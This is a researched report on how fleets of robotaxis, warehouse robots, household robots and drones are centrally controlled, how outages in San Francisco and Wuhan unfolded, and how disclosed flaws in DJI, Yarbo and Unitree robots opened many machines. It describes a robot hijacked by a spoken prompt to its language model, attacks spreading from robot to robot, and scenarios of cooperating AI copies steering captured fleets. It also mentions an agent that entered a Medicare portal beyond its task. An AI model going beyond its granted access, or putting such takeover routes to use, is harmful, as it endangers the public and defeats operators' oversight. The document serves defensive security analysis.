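Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent Alphabet, had more than 2,500 cars at the end of 2025, Cyprus Mail reported. By August 2026 it was deploying cars in 15 American cities, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). Each car has cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. Jacobs explains in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark* that the car constantly checks its sensor readings against a stored map. The car chooses its own lane and speed, while Waymo's servers supply its trips, maps and software.

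When it is unclear how a Waymo car should proceed, the car sends a question to the company's remote assistance staff. Waymo said in a 2024 blog post that the staff can answer the question or suggest a path, but that the car's own software keeps driving and can reject the suggestion. Someone who stole a staff member's account would therefore not gain direct control of the car. Other operators give their remote staff more or less control.

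Baidu, the Chinese internet company, runs a robotaxi service called Apollo Go. By mid-2026 it covered 28 cities and had driven more than 350 million kilometres, over 240 million of them with nobody at the wheel, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). Its largest operation is in Wuhan, but press reports disagree about how many cars it has there. The Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* reports hundreds in Wuhan and more than 1,000 in total, while Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch* reports more than 1,000 in Wuhan alone.

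Tesla began its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in 2025 with only a few cars, but it also sends driving software to the cars it has sold. In December 2023 it recalled about two million of them in the United States through an over-the-air update. Those cars have people in the driver's seat who can brake. If Tesla lets more of them drive without anyone watching the road, it will control a fleet hundreds of times larger than Waymo's through the same update channel.

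### Warehouse and household robots

Amazon announced in July 2025 that it had deployed its millionth robot, in a network of more than 300 buildings, or about 3,300 robots per building. Most are low, wheeled machines that carry goods to staff. Central software assigns jobs and manages traffic, while each robot controls its own motors and stops for obstacles. A robot that loses contact with this software gets no information about which routes are free, so it can do little but wait.

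In the same announcement, Amazon introduced DeepFleet, an AI model that coordinates the robots' movements. The company expected it to shorten their travel times by 10%. A flaw in a model like this could slow many warehouses at once. It would be less likely to injure anyone than a flaw in a robotaxi's model, because many of the robots work in areas closed to people.

Household robots depend less on a control server from minute to minute. A robot vacuum cleaner typically uses its own computer to map rooms and avoid furniture. The owner's phone usually connects to it through the maker's servers, even from the next room. If those servers fail, most models still start when someone presses the button on top. iRobot, which makes the Roomba, says it has sold more than 50 million robots, though many older ones have no network connection. The maker can send new software to every connected robot it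 has sold.

Some household robots can do almost nothing on their own. Moxie, a talking robot for children, relied on AI models in data centres. When its maker, Embodied, announced in December 2024 that it was closing, it warned that the robots would soon stop working. The cause was a lack of money, not an attack or a bad update. Embodied later released software that lets owners run a substitute server at home.

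### Humanoids

Humanoid robot makers have not settled on one control design. In February 2025, the American company Figure announced that its model, Helix, ran entirely on the robots' own computers, and showed two robots running identical copies of it to put away groceries together. Such a robot could continue a learned task after losing its network connection. Agility Robotics, whose humanoids move containers in warehouses, manages them through a cloud service called Arc, which also connects them to other warehouse machines. Each robot keeps its own balance, but customers' work orders and Agility's software reach it through shared systems.

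NEO, a household humanoid that the company 1X began selling in October 2025, can also be controlled more directly. If NEO doesn't know how to do a chore, the owner can schedule a session in which a 1X employee operates it remotely. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review notes that developers usually get training data for humanoids by recording people as they operate the robots remotely. But anyone who captures the remote link can also operate the robot. Each operator can control only one robot at a time, so misusing a fleet this way would be slow unless an AI took the operator's place.

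### Delivery drones and military drones

A delivery drone usually receives its route from the operator's servers before take-off and flies it using its own computer. One pilot on the ground can supervise many drones and tell any of them to turn back or land. A drone that loses contact can't simply stop, as a pavement robot can, so it follows a plan stored on board, which may be to finish the trip, return or land.

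The machines in a fleet still share on-board software. In December 2024, two Amazon delivery drones shut off their motors in mid-air and fell at a test site in Oregon, because faulty lidar readings in the rain indicated that they were on the ground. Bloomberg reported in 2025, from investigators' documents, that a software update had made the lidar more prone to such errors. Nobody was hurt. Amazon paused its drone deliveries in January 2025 and changed the software.

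Military drones work under very different conditions, because an enemy is trying to cut the link between drone and pilot. Most of the drones in Ukraine have had one pilot each, so they are far from being a fleet that one command can move. Radio jamming has pushed armies away from this arrangement. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review describes two remedies. A drone can trail a fibre-optic cable, which keeps its pilot in control, or carry an AI that recognises targets and navigates without a pilot. Ukraine combined human pilots with automation when it attacked Russian airfields with 117 drones in June 2025. Its security service said that each drone had its own pilot, and that if the signal failed, an AI took over and followed a planned route.

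Swarms, in which drones coordinate with one another, are also in use, but the known examples are small. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that a Ukrainian unit had used software from the company Swarmer more than 100 times, typically with three drones. People chose the target area, and the drones decided together when each would strike. The developers had tested the software with 25 drones. Some takeover scenarios involve swarms of thousands, far more than in these examples, though the software might well handle larger numbers before long. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review warns that networked swarms give an enemy new opportunities for cyberattacks and jamming.

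| Fleet | What the machine decides | What the servers supply | Who can send commands or updates | If the link fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxis | Steering, braking, lane and speed | Trips, maps, software, answers to questions | Operator's engineers, dispatchers and remote staff | Car may drive on, pull over or stop in its lane |
| Warehouse robots | Motor control, stopping for obstacles | Jobs and traffic management | Operator of the warehouse | Robot generally has to wait |
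| Household robots | Mapping and movement, in most models | App commands, sometimes speech | Owner, through the maker's servers; maker | Basic functions usually continue |
| Humanoids | Balance, and often whole tasks | Work orders, updates, remote operation | Maker, customer, remote operators | Learned tasks may continue, but remote help stops |
| Delivery drones | Flight along a set route | Routes and instructions to return or land | Operator and supervising pilot | Drone follows a stored plan |
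| Military drones | Little in some, navigation and targeting in others | Targets and missions, often from a single pilot | Armed forces and software suppliers | Drone crashes, returns or continues alone |

The table describes normal designs. Robotaxis are the clearest public example of how these designs behave when something goes wrong, because stopped cars can block traffic, unlike stopped robot vacuums.

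### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, some 130,000 customers according to Jacobs. Traffic lights went out across the city. Waymo had more than 800 cars in the Bay Area at the time.

The cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes sent remote staff a request to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo had introduced these checks when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller outages. This time the requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and cars waited at junctions with their hazard lights flashing.

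Much of a fleet can stall when its cars need help from remote staff more often than usual. Suppose 800 cars share 20 staff, who take two minutes over each question and so can answer 600 an hour. On a normal day each car asks once every four hours, which makes 200 questions an hour, and hardly any car waits. In a blackout, each car asks once for every half-hour of driving, which would make 1,600 questions an hour if all the cars kept moving. But cars stop while they wait for an answer, so the queue grows until only 300 are moving. Those 300 ask 600 questions an hour, as many as the staff can answer, and the other 500 stand still for about 50 minutes each time they ask. Doubling the staff or halving how often each car asks while driving would cut the number standing still to 200.

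Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, pointed out that some robotaxis were also blocking other robotaxis, so someone might have to free particular cars first. That is difficult if remote staff handle each car as a separate case. The calculation above leaves this out, so the real delays could be longer than it predicts.

When city officials asked people to stay off the streets, Waymo used its central control to pause the service, have the cars pull over and park, and bring them back to their depots in waves. Rides resumed the next day. The company then updated the whole fleet to give each car information about power cuts, so that the cars can cross dark junctions more readily. The change should shorten the queue in the next blackout, but it also removes some human checks.

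Philip Koopman, a self-driving car safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Cyprus Mail that the blackout was "just a shot across the bow" compared with an earthquake. He and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the American road safety regulator, want operators to meet extra requirements once their fleets pass a certain size. Cummings also wants backup remote staff for catastrophic failures. This seems right, since a company that hires for the average day will be short of staff when all its cars need help.

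### The Wuhan stoppage

At 8:57 pm on 31 March 2026, people in Wuhan started calling the police about Apollo Go cars stopped in the middle of the road, according to the police notice that HK01 quotes in *蘿蔔快跑癱瘓？*. The police attributed the stoppage to a "system malfunction", gave no details and said that nobody was hurt. Most reports put the number of cars at around 100, though Carscoops put it at about 200.

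Some of the cars had stopped on elevated ring roads, where traffic moves fast and there are no traffic lights. Passengers could open the doors but had nowhere to go. One man told reporters that he spent nearly two hours in the middle of the road with lorries passing on both sides. The emergency button didn't help, and his calls on the car's phone kept disconnecting. Eventually the car drove itself to the edge of the road, and police and Baidu staff got him out at about eleven. Carscoops reported several collisions.

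TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) cites analysts who suspected that a fault in the software or the cloud connection had triggered a safe stop, and that the designers hadn't allowed for so many cars stopping at the same time. In July, The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026) reported that the government had not published a cause. Baidu had still not explained what happened when FintecDaily looked into it in September.

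There are two unofficial explanations for why Baidu's robotaxis stopped in Wuhan. The Taiwanese news site NOWnews, in *中國百輛「蘿蔔快跑」癱瘓釀事故初步原因曝！傳北京停發牌照*, relays a report that investigators had preliminarily found that Baidu engineers ordered the cars to stop where they were and collect data. Carscoops traces this claim to one unnamed source. The investigators' final report was due by the end of May. A July article from the Chinese portal 凤凰网, *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), instead states that the cars lost contact with the cloud and that each then followed its rule for minimising risk, which was to stop on the spot.

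The passengers' accounts fit a lost connection somewhat better. One said the car was jerky from the moment it set off. Another saw fault warnings for more than ten minutes before the car stopped, which would be odd if a sudden order had halted it. Baidu's staff also blamed the network that night. But if Baidu really had 1,000 cars in Wuhan, most of them seem not to have stopped. That would fit engineers sending the order to a chosen group, but also a network fault that affected only part of the city. Both explanations could be true, for example if a request for data overloaded the connection.

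Whether engineers ordered the stop or the connection failed matters to anyone defending a fleet. If engineers gave the order, staff could halt at least 100 moving cars without checking that they had reached a safe place, and an intruder with the same access could have done so too. If the connection failed, an attacker might get the same result by jamming it, without needing a password. Either way, the cars needed an onboard rule that made them leave the fast lane before stopping whenever they still could. One car drove itself to the roadside after two hours, so it was evidently able to move by then.

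Baidu suspended its service throughout Wuhan the next day. China then stopped issuing new robotaxi permits nationwide, as The Straits Times reported in *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*. Officials summoned eight companies and told them to inspect their own systems. The government started granting permits again in July, after an industry-wide review. In August, some people in Wuhan's outlying districts could book Apollo Go cars again.

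That month, China also published a mandatory safety standard for automated driving, which takes effect in July 2027. It sets out when and how a car must carry out a minimum-risk manoeuvre, according to Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety*. The June draft also required cars to cope on their own when the connection is unstable or remote assistance fails, 凤凰网 reported. That requirement would have helped in both San Francisco and Wuhan.

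### Flat batteries on the Fourth of July

Waymo's next large stoppage in San Francisco began in a traffic jam rather than with a server failure or a power cut. Crowds heading home from fireworks filled the streets on the Fourth of July weekend in 2026. Trock (2026) reported in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* that Waymo's electric cars sat in the jam until some of them apparently ran out of charge. Angry drivers got out to shout at the empty cars. Waymo's staff and the fire department needed several hours to reach the cars and move them. Two other Waymo cars caught fire after driving over fireworks, but nobody was hurt.

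Trock relies largely on news reports and videos and gives no count of the cars, so it is hard to compare the scale with that of the blackout. Each battery ran down separately, but the cars were in the same jam, and every car that died made the jam longer for those behind it. The failures spread through the traffic without any messages between the cars, so dividing the fleet's network into segments would not stop them. A remote command could not move a car with a flat battery either.

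Common control could have helped earlier in the evening. An operator that knows the charge of every car can keep those with half-empty batteries away from the fireworks, or send them home before the crowds leave. Human taxi drivers each make this decision separately, and some make it badly, but if a fleet's dispatcher gets it wrong, many cars are likely to run low on charge at the same time.

### Waymo leaves the freeways

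On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction zone on a freeway near San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The same day, Waymo used its control over the fleet to stop driverless freeway rides in every market that had them, including those in Arizona, Texas and Florida, where California has no authority (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

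Waymo had allowed freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas, according to WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways*. It kept its cars running on city streets and continued freeway testing outside California with trained staff behind the wheel. So an operator can withdraw one kind of driving from a whole fleet without stopping any cars in traffic, which is much safer than what happened in Wuhan. The restriction still hurts the business, because airport trips bring in a lot of money and are slow without freeways.

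This was Waymo's second attempt to fix the problem. It had paused freeway rides in May after similar incidents, recalled 3,800 vehicles in June and returned to the freeways in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides after California DMV says the robotaxis*. A robotaxi recall can be a software update, so central control lets the company change every car quickly without bringing any into a garage, but it doesn't ensure that the repair works. Four months later, three Waymo cars drove into a construction zone, which suggests a shared blind spot. By the end of November the company had issued two more recalls, one of them for a problem it couldn't yet fix, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

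Robotaxis still have a strong record on ordinary crashes. Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Waymo did the analysis itself, and the result depends on how well it matched the human drivers to the roads its cars use, but a moderate error in that comparison would not eliminate such a large gap. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, has claimed that Apollo Go is about ten times as safe as human drivers, according to Gasgoo's *Robin Li states at APEC that Apollo Go's safety record is approximately* (2026). That claim is harder to assess without the crash counts and details of the human drivers used for comparison.

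Waymo's safety record is partly due to shared software, and it would be a mistake to give up that benefit to avoid an occasional blocked junction. But its crash rate doesn't count harm from a stalled car that delays an ambulance, and it is weak evidence about rare faults that affect the whole fleet.

### How much control operators share

Each company has strong control over its whole fleet, but little control is shared between companies. Waymo could park its San Francisco fleet, change how all its cars treat dark signals, and take them off freeways in four states. When Baidu's cars stopped in Wuhan, the rival services Pony AI and WeRide kept running normally in other cities. Elon Musk said the San Francisco blackout had not affected Tesla's cars, but those cars had people at the wheel, so this is poor evidence of how a second driverless fleet would have performed. Two fleets with separate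 servers could still stop together if neither could handle the same power cut.

Booking services are beginning to connect fleets run by different companies. Singh reported that passengers in Dubai can order a Baidu car through Uber, and that Uber and Lyft have agreed to test Baidu's cars in London. Uber also takes bookings for Waymo cars in some American cities. An intruder at Uber could do much the same things as one with a dispatcher's password, except that false bookings could crowd cars from several companies into one street.

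Operators and makers also rent computers from the same few suppliers. On 7 December 2021, a failure at Amazon's cloud business disrupted the apps that Amazon's warehouse and delivery workers use, and some Roomba owners couldn't control their vacuum cleaners by phone. These machines have different makers and do unrelated jobs, but they depended on the same data centres. The robots were undamaged, and service returned within the day.

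Shared AI models may prove more important, especially for humanoids. Google DeepMind has offered its Gemini Robotics models to several robot makers, and in January 2026 it announced a partnership with Boston Dynamics to put them into the Atlas humanoid. Nvidia gives away a humanoid model called GR00T and sells the computers that many robot makers use to run their own models. A similar trend is appearing in weapons. In 2025, the drone software company Auterion agreed to supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits that fit drones from different manufacturers.

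Such suppliers make operators' fleets less separate, though more for some dangers than for others. A blind spot or planted behaviour in a widely used model could appear in robots from a dozen brands, even if their servers aren't connected. Sending all those robots an order at the same moment would be much harder, because in most cases each maker signs the new model and delivers it through its own update channel. That protection would disappear if makers let a supplier run the model in its own data centre and send instructions directly to the machines. For an owner who wants to know how many other robots could fail alongside their own, the robot's brand is becoming less useful than knowing who trained the model and where it runs.

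## Whether one breach gives control of many machines

Several times, a single breach has opened thousands of machines at once, all from the same maker. Mostly, this has let people see where the machines are, what their cameras show and which rooms they have mapped. In the public cases so far, the people who got in made only a few machines move, usually one at a time. How far they could have gone depended on how they got in. Some went through a central server that every machine connects to, some used a flaw shared by a whole product line, and a few made one compromised robot take over another by radio.

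### The Jeep recall of 2015

Working from Miller's home in July 2015, security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep Cherokee that Andy Greenberg, a reporter for Wired, was driving on a motorway near St Louis. They cut the transmission, so the accelerator stopped working and the car slowed down in traffic. Later, in a car park, they disabled the brakes and the Jeep slid into a ditch. They got in through the entertainment system, which had its own mobile phone connection. Other Fiat Chrysler models had the same system, and the researchers estimated that as many as 471,000 vulnerable vehicles were on the road.

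Three days after Wired published the story, Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles. The mobile operator, Sprint, had already blocked the route in its network, which protected all the cars at once. Fiat Chrysler posted USB sticks to owners to repair the software, but some owners presumably never used them.

The recall covered 1.4 million vehicles, but the researchers had taken remote control of only one, which they owned. In most later cases, too, someone could have reached far more machines than they did.

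### The DJI Romo

Early in 2026 Sammy Azdoufal, who leads AI strategy at a holiday rental company, bought a Romo, a robot vacuum cleaner from the Chinese drone maker DJI. He wanted to steer it with a PlayStation controller, so he wrote a remote-control app with the help of Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding assistant. When he connected the app to DJI's servers using his own vacuum's login, thousands of other people's vacuums also responded.

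Romos exchange messages with their owners' phones through a central relay, on which each vacuum has its own channel. Business Standard (2026) explains that a login should open only the channel of the owner's machine. DJI's relay checked that the login was genuine but not which vacuum it belonged to, so any customer's login could open every vacuum's channel. DJI pointed out that it had always encrypted the connection. DroneXL (2026) agrees but considers this irrelevant, because encryption protects messages from outsiders and Azdoufal was a customer with a valid login.

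The Verge's *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor* describes a demonstration Azdoufal gave a reporter on 10 February. In nine minutes, his laptop listed 6,700 devices in 24 countries and collected more than 100,000 of their messages. These included serial numbers, the rooms each vacuum was cleaning, the distance it had travelled and the obstacles it had met. The larger figure in the title of Sims's *A developer accidentally gained control of more than 10,000 DJI devices* includes DJI's home batteries, which used the same servers. The reporter wondered whether the AI had made the robots up, so he asked a colleague who was testing a Romo for its serial number. With only that number, Azdoufal could tell that the vacuum was cleaning the living room with 80% of its battery left, and he produced an accurate floor plan of the colleague's home.

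It is less clear which vacuums he could move. Azdoufal said he had been able to drive the vacuums and see and hear through them, and that he had tested this with a friend. But DJI had restricted that kind of access before the demonstration, and he could not drive the colleague's vacuum or use its camera or microphone. He did show live video from his own Romo without entering its security PIN. DJI admitted in a statement to The Verge that strangers could in theory have watched live video, but did not mention driving. Azdoufal received data from about 6,700 robots, but no reporter saw him move a stranger's vacuum, so headlines about one man controlling 7,000 robots go further than the evidence.

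DJI says its own staff found the fault in late January and that two outside researchers then reported it through the company's reward scheme, according to DroneDJ (2026). Azdoufal doubts that DJI found it first. DJI's first fix, on 8 February, missed some servers. On 10 February a spokesperson told The Verge that DJI had resolved the problem the week before, but half an hour later the reporter watched thousands of vacuums appear on Azdoufal's map. A second fix that day covered the remaining servers, and by the next morning Azdoufal could not reach any robots, including his own. Owners did not have to install anything because the fault was in the servers.

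DJI says in *Security and Continuous Improvement* that it found no evidence that anyone misused customers' data, though its earlier statement attributed nearly all of the suspicious activity to researchers, with "a handful of potential exceptions". Azdoufal also reported two more flaws that the February fixes had not closed, and DJI promised to deal with the remaining problems within weeks.

DJI ran separate servers for the United States, Europe and China, but Azdoufal could get into all of them because the same login worked everywhere. Segmenting the network therefore did nothing to contain the breach.

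The repair, checking who owns each machine, would also do little to protect a commercial fleet. The delivery company owns all 1,000 of its robots, so an intruder using its account would pass the check for every robot. The company needs limits within the account as well, such as a separate login for each district.

### What the AI assistant contributed

Azdoufal says he isn't a security professional. According to Malwarebytes' *Hobby coder accidentally creates vacuum robot army* (2026), he used Claude Code to take apart DJI's phone app, work out how it communicated with the servers, extract his own login and write a new app. A specialist could have done this by hand, though probably more slowly. After that he needed no skill, because the relay sent him everybody's messages.

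Malwarebytes concludes that AI tools let far more people look for such flaws, and *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* (Lichtenberg, 2026) makes the same argument. That is plausible for simple flaws, but DJI had left out a basic check, so the case is weak evidence that the same methods would get a beginner into a fleet with good defences.

When more people look for faults, more people also report them. Azdoufal told DJI and the press what he had found, and by then others had found it too. But if several people come across a fault within a few weeks, a burglar could too, and would keep it secret. An AI agent might also find it while doing a harmless job, much as OpenAI's agent got into the Medicare portal.

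### Lawnmowers with one password

In May 2026 the German security researcher Andreas Makris publicly reported similar faults in garden robots from Yarbo, a company based in Shenzhen. An attacker could do more damage with these than with a vacuum cleaner, because they weigh about 200 pounds (90 kilograms), move on tank treads and can carry mower blades or a snowblower.

Every Yarbo robot had the same administrator password. If an owner changed it, the next software update changed it back. Yarbo's repair staff could also reach every robot through a remote access channel that owners could not turn off. Hollister (2026), in *A hacker ran me over with a robot lawn mower*, reports that Makris was tracking more than 11,000 of the robots worldwide, although Fox News puts the number affected at roughly 6,000. Makris could read owners' email addresses, Wi-Fi passwords and exact locations. Hollister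 visited two of the owners, who confirmed that the passwords Makris had for them were correct.

While Hollister watched by video, Makris also interrupted a robot mowing a field in New York State and steered it with a joystick on his screen. Then, with the owner's permission, he took over a mower in California from nearly 6,000 miles away and drove it onto Hollister, who had lain down in its path. The blades were off, and the robot was in reverse so that its treads would touch him first. It still pinned him to the ground until Makris moved it away. This is the clearest public demonstration that someone on another continent could use a household robot to injure a person.

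Yarbo first told Makris that his robot was "completely secure". The day after Makris published, Yarbo's co-founder Kenneth Kohlmann wrote that the core findings were accurate. In that notice, Yarbo (2026) said it had temporarily closed the remote access channels and reset the administrator passwords. Yarbo says a later update gave each robot its own login and let people send commands only to robots they own or have permission to use. These checks are similar to the ones DJI had left out.

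### Unitree's walking robots

Unitree, a Chinese company, is one of the largest makers of four-legged and humanoid robots, and researchers have found more flaws in its robots than in any other company's. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches of the security company Alias Robotics told IEEE Spectrum that this is partly because researchers can afford to buy Unitree's robots (*Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*, 2025). The higher number of known flaws is therefore poor evidence that rival robots are safer.

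In April 2025, researchers reported a backdoor in the Go1, a four-legged robot made by the Chinese company Unitree. The robot used another company's service for remote connections. According to Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025), Unitree said that hackers had illegally obtained the management key for this service and used it to change data and programs on customers' robots. Unitree also said that its newer models were unaffected.

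On 20 September 2025, Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed another problem with those newer models, a flaw in the Bluetooth connection that owners use to set up Wi-Fi on the Go2 and B2 four-legged robots and the G1 and H1 humanoids. All of these models used the same encryption keys, so anyone who had the keys from one robot could pose as the owner of any other within Bluetooth range, typically a few metres or tens of metres, and take full control of its computer. The researchers warned that a captured robot could use its own Bluetooth to find others nearby and take them over without anyone's help.

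Makris and Finisterre published a milder demonstration, which restarts a robot. They had first written to Unitree in May, and by July the company had stopped answering. Nine days after the disclosure, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would send them out soon.

Three months later, the research firm Darknavy demonstrated such a spread at GEEKCon, a security event in Shanghai. It hijacked a humanoid robot by speaking to it, according to Slashdot's *Researchers Show Some Robots Can Be Hijacked Just Through Spoken Commands*. That robot then passed the attack by short-range radio to a second one and took it over within minutes. The second robot had no network connection, OODA Loop notes, so keeping a robot off the internet isn't enough to protect it from nearby robots.

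Darknavy also took control of a Unitree humanoid in a demonstration that Qiao (2025) describes in *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn*. After about a minute, the robot stopped responding to its controller and rushed at the reporter, swinging its fist. At a conference in Hamburg that month, the same team presented an attack that could reach more robots. Qu, in *Skynet Starter Kit*, states that a single sentence could trick the robot's language model into handing over control, and that a flaw in Unitree's cloud service extended that control to any Unitree robot on the internet. That would be a very large number of robots, but the demonstrations in heise's *39C3* involve individual machines.

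In February 2026, the American government's vulnerability database listed a weakness in Unitree's robot updates as CVE-2026-1442. Unitree encrypts its update files, but an attacker can obtain the key material that protects them, alter a file, and have a robot accept it as genuine. The database's entry, NVD (2026), says this appeared to affect everything Unitree was selling at the time, but that nobody had publicly documented a way to insert an altered update without the owner's knowledge. An attacker who wanted to reach many robots at once would still need a way to deliver the file, for example by breaking into the server that sends out the real updates.

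In August 2026 the researcher Olivier Laflamme published two more ways to take over a G1, after about three months of work. One of them depended on a fault much like DJI's. Each G1 has a secret key, and Unitree's cloud service would unlock that key for anyone with a free account, without checking whether the account owned the robot. An attacker within Bluetooth range could then take full control of the robot, which weighs about 90 pounds (40 kilograms), and turn off its collision detection. A captured G1 could also attack other G1s nearby, though Laflamme tested this on just two robots in one room, according to *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026).

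Unitree handled this report much better than the one in 2025. It added the ownership check within about two months and paid Laflamme $5,000, and he called the cooperation close to ideal. But the check fixed only the problem on Unitree's servers. The Bluetooth faults are in the robots, and when Laflamme published, nobody had confirmed a software version that fixed them, according to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026). Owners could also still get the keys to their own robots, so if a warehouse had 50 G1s on one account, someone who stole that account could probably get all 50 keys.

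### Reach, control and repair

| Case | Route | Machines open to attack | Machines people took over | Control they showed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeep, 2015 | Flaw in a product line, through the mobile network | About 1.4 million recalled | One | Transmission and brakes |
| Unitree set-up flaw, September 2025 | Flaw in a product line, by Bluetooth | At least four models, within radio range | No count published | Full control of the computer; the published version only restarts the robot |
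| GEEKCon, December 2025 | Machine to machine, by radio | Unknown | Two | Takeover of a second, offline robot |
| DJI Romo, February 2026 | Central server | About 6,700 vacuums | Azdoufal's own, perhaps a friend's | Data and maps from strangers' vacuums, video from his own |
| Unitree updates, February 2026 | Flaw in a product line | All current models | None reported | None |
| Yarbo, May 2026 | Central server and shared password | 6,000 to 11,000 | At least two, one at a time | Driving and cameras |
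| Unitree G1, August 2026 | Missing server check, then Bluetooth | Any G1 within radio range | Two | Full control of the computer |

A fault in a central server has given access to the most robots, and from anywhere in the world. It has also been the quickest to repair, because the maker can correct it in one place. DJI says its repair took about two weeks. An attacker can exploit a radio flaw only from nearby or through a captured robot nearby, but the maker has to change every machine to fix it. Unitree said it could fix one flaw in the G1's radio remote control only in its next generation of hardware, according to heise.

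The radio cases also don't show how far an attack would spread, because an experiment with two robots can't measure how many others each captured robot would take over. In a warehouse full of G1s, each could take over several. Privately owned robots scattered across a city would mostly have no other robot in range, so the attack would soon die out.

### The nearest things to a captured fleet

As of early December 2026, no public report describes an intruder who made a whole fleet of robots or driverless cars move together, a captured fleet that injured anyone, or a single breach that gave control of robots from several makers. A few cases come close in one respect.

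In 2024 hackers took over Ecovacs robot vacuums in several American cities and used them to shout racist abuse through the speakers and chase pets, according to Malwarebytes. The victims were not volunteers, but the known cases involve individual homes, not a fleet acting together.

Robots have also hurt people, apparently without being hacked. Qiao quotes a researcher who says an out-of-control robot injured a colleague's foot and a four-legged robot ran into children at a Beijing robot show in August 2025. He does not blame a hacker for either incident. Neither unofficial explanation of the Wuhan stoppage involves hacking.

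The best evidence that one weakness can expose machines from several brands comes from cameras. Azdoufal later found that he could view about 1.1 million baby monitors and security cameras in 118 countries, sold under brand names that include Arenti, Boifun and ieGeek, according to Information Age. One company, Meari Technology, had made them all, and they shared weak default passwords. Cameras can't move around as robots can, but robots that several brands buy from one manufacturer could have the same weakness. Darknavy broke into robots from two makers, Unitree and Deep Robotics, but it had to break into each maker's robots separately.

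In September 2022, hackers also sent dozens of cars to one part of Moscow by placing false orders with the Russian company Yandex Taxi, causing a traffic jam. The human drivers could leave once they realised what had happened, but driverless taxis that accepted the same orders would have to wait for somebody at the company to notice.

This record offers only limited reassurance, because researchers avoid taking control of many machines at once. Driving thousands of strangers' mowers at the same time would be a crime and could kill someone, so Makris moved a few and stopped. The record does suggest that criminals have so far seen little profit in capturing robots. Recorded Future's *Hacking Embodied AI* calls a major incident in the next decade "almost certain". But the security company, which sells protection against such attacks, would count a long factory stoppage or a case of industrial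 espionage as a major incident, and either could happen without anyone capturing a fleet.

An attacker with access to thousands of robots would also have to decide what each one should do. A program could command all 11,000 Yarbos to drive forward, but one would hit a fence while another crossed a road. Stopping them all, or making them all spin their blades, would be much easier than hunting for people in 11,000 different gardens. Makris steered by joystick, watching one camera at a time. Doing that with every robot at once would take something like Karnofsky's cooperating copies of an AI.

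## Whether AI agents on a shared system act together

Steering thousands of captured machines at once would probably take many cooperating copies of an AI. But AI agents can seem to act together without cooperating. Suppose ten of the delivery company's robots leave their routes and gather outside a bank. They may all have misread the same road sign, one may have sent the others a false message, or they may have agreed to go there, knowing the company would object. These cases would look the same to a passer-by but need different defences. Using different models might prevent the shared mistake and checking messages might stop the false one, but neither would do much to stop robots from cooperating deliberately.

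### The same choice at the same time

In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had 50 copies of a small GPT model choose between two identical roads every day. A road took 20 minutes when empty and 100 when everyone used it, so an even split gave everyone a 60-minute trip. When the agents got a daily tip naming the road less crowded the day before, the average trip took 64 minutes. The researchers then added a sentence warning that many drivers would see the tip and switch, so the named road might become congested.

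With the warning, about 96% of the agents took the same road, and the average trip rose to 95 minutes. When 47 agents were on one road and three on the other, any agent in the jam could have cut its trip from 95 minutes to 26 by switching alone. Hardly any did, even after 100 rounds. The agents could not talk to one another, and most apparently stayed because they expected the others to switch.

Six groups of 20 people who received the same tip and warning stayed close to an even split between the two roads. Claude and Gemini models shifted in the same direction as the GPT model but did not all settle on one road, and one rewording of the warning weakened the effect. The size of the jam therefore depends heavily on the model and the message. Choosing a road by coin toss would have given an average trip of 60.8 minutes, so choosing at random can work better than trying to predict what others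 will do.

Giving the agents different information can also help. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents running a model called Sol chose between two places to send job requests. A group could finish all eight jobs only if at least six requests went to the first place and two to the second. When all nine agents saw the same number in their instructions, none of the 24 groups finished all eight jobs, and 17 sent every request to the first place. When each agent saw a different number, nine of the 24 groups finished all eight.

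### When one robot misleads the others

*Propagating Unsafe Actions in LLM Controlled Multi-Robot Collaboration via Single Robot Compromise* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, May 2026) tested whether one compromised robot could draw its team into unsafe actions. Each simulated robot had its own language model, which read messages from the other robots and chose simple actions such as moving, sending a message or switching on a camera. The researchers played an attacker who could talk to only one robot and could not change its software.

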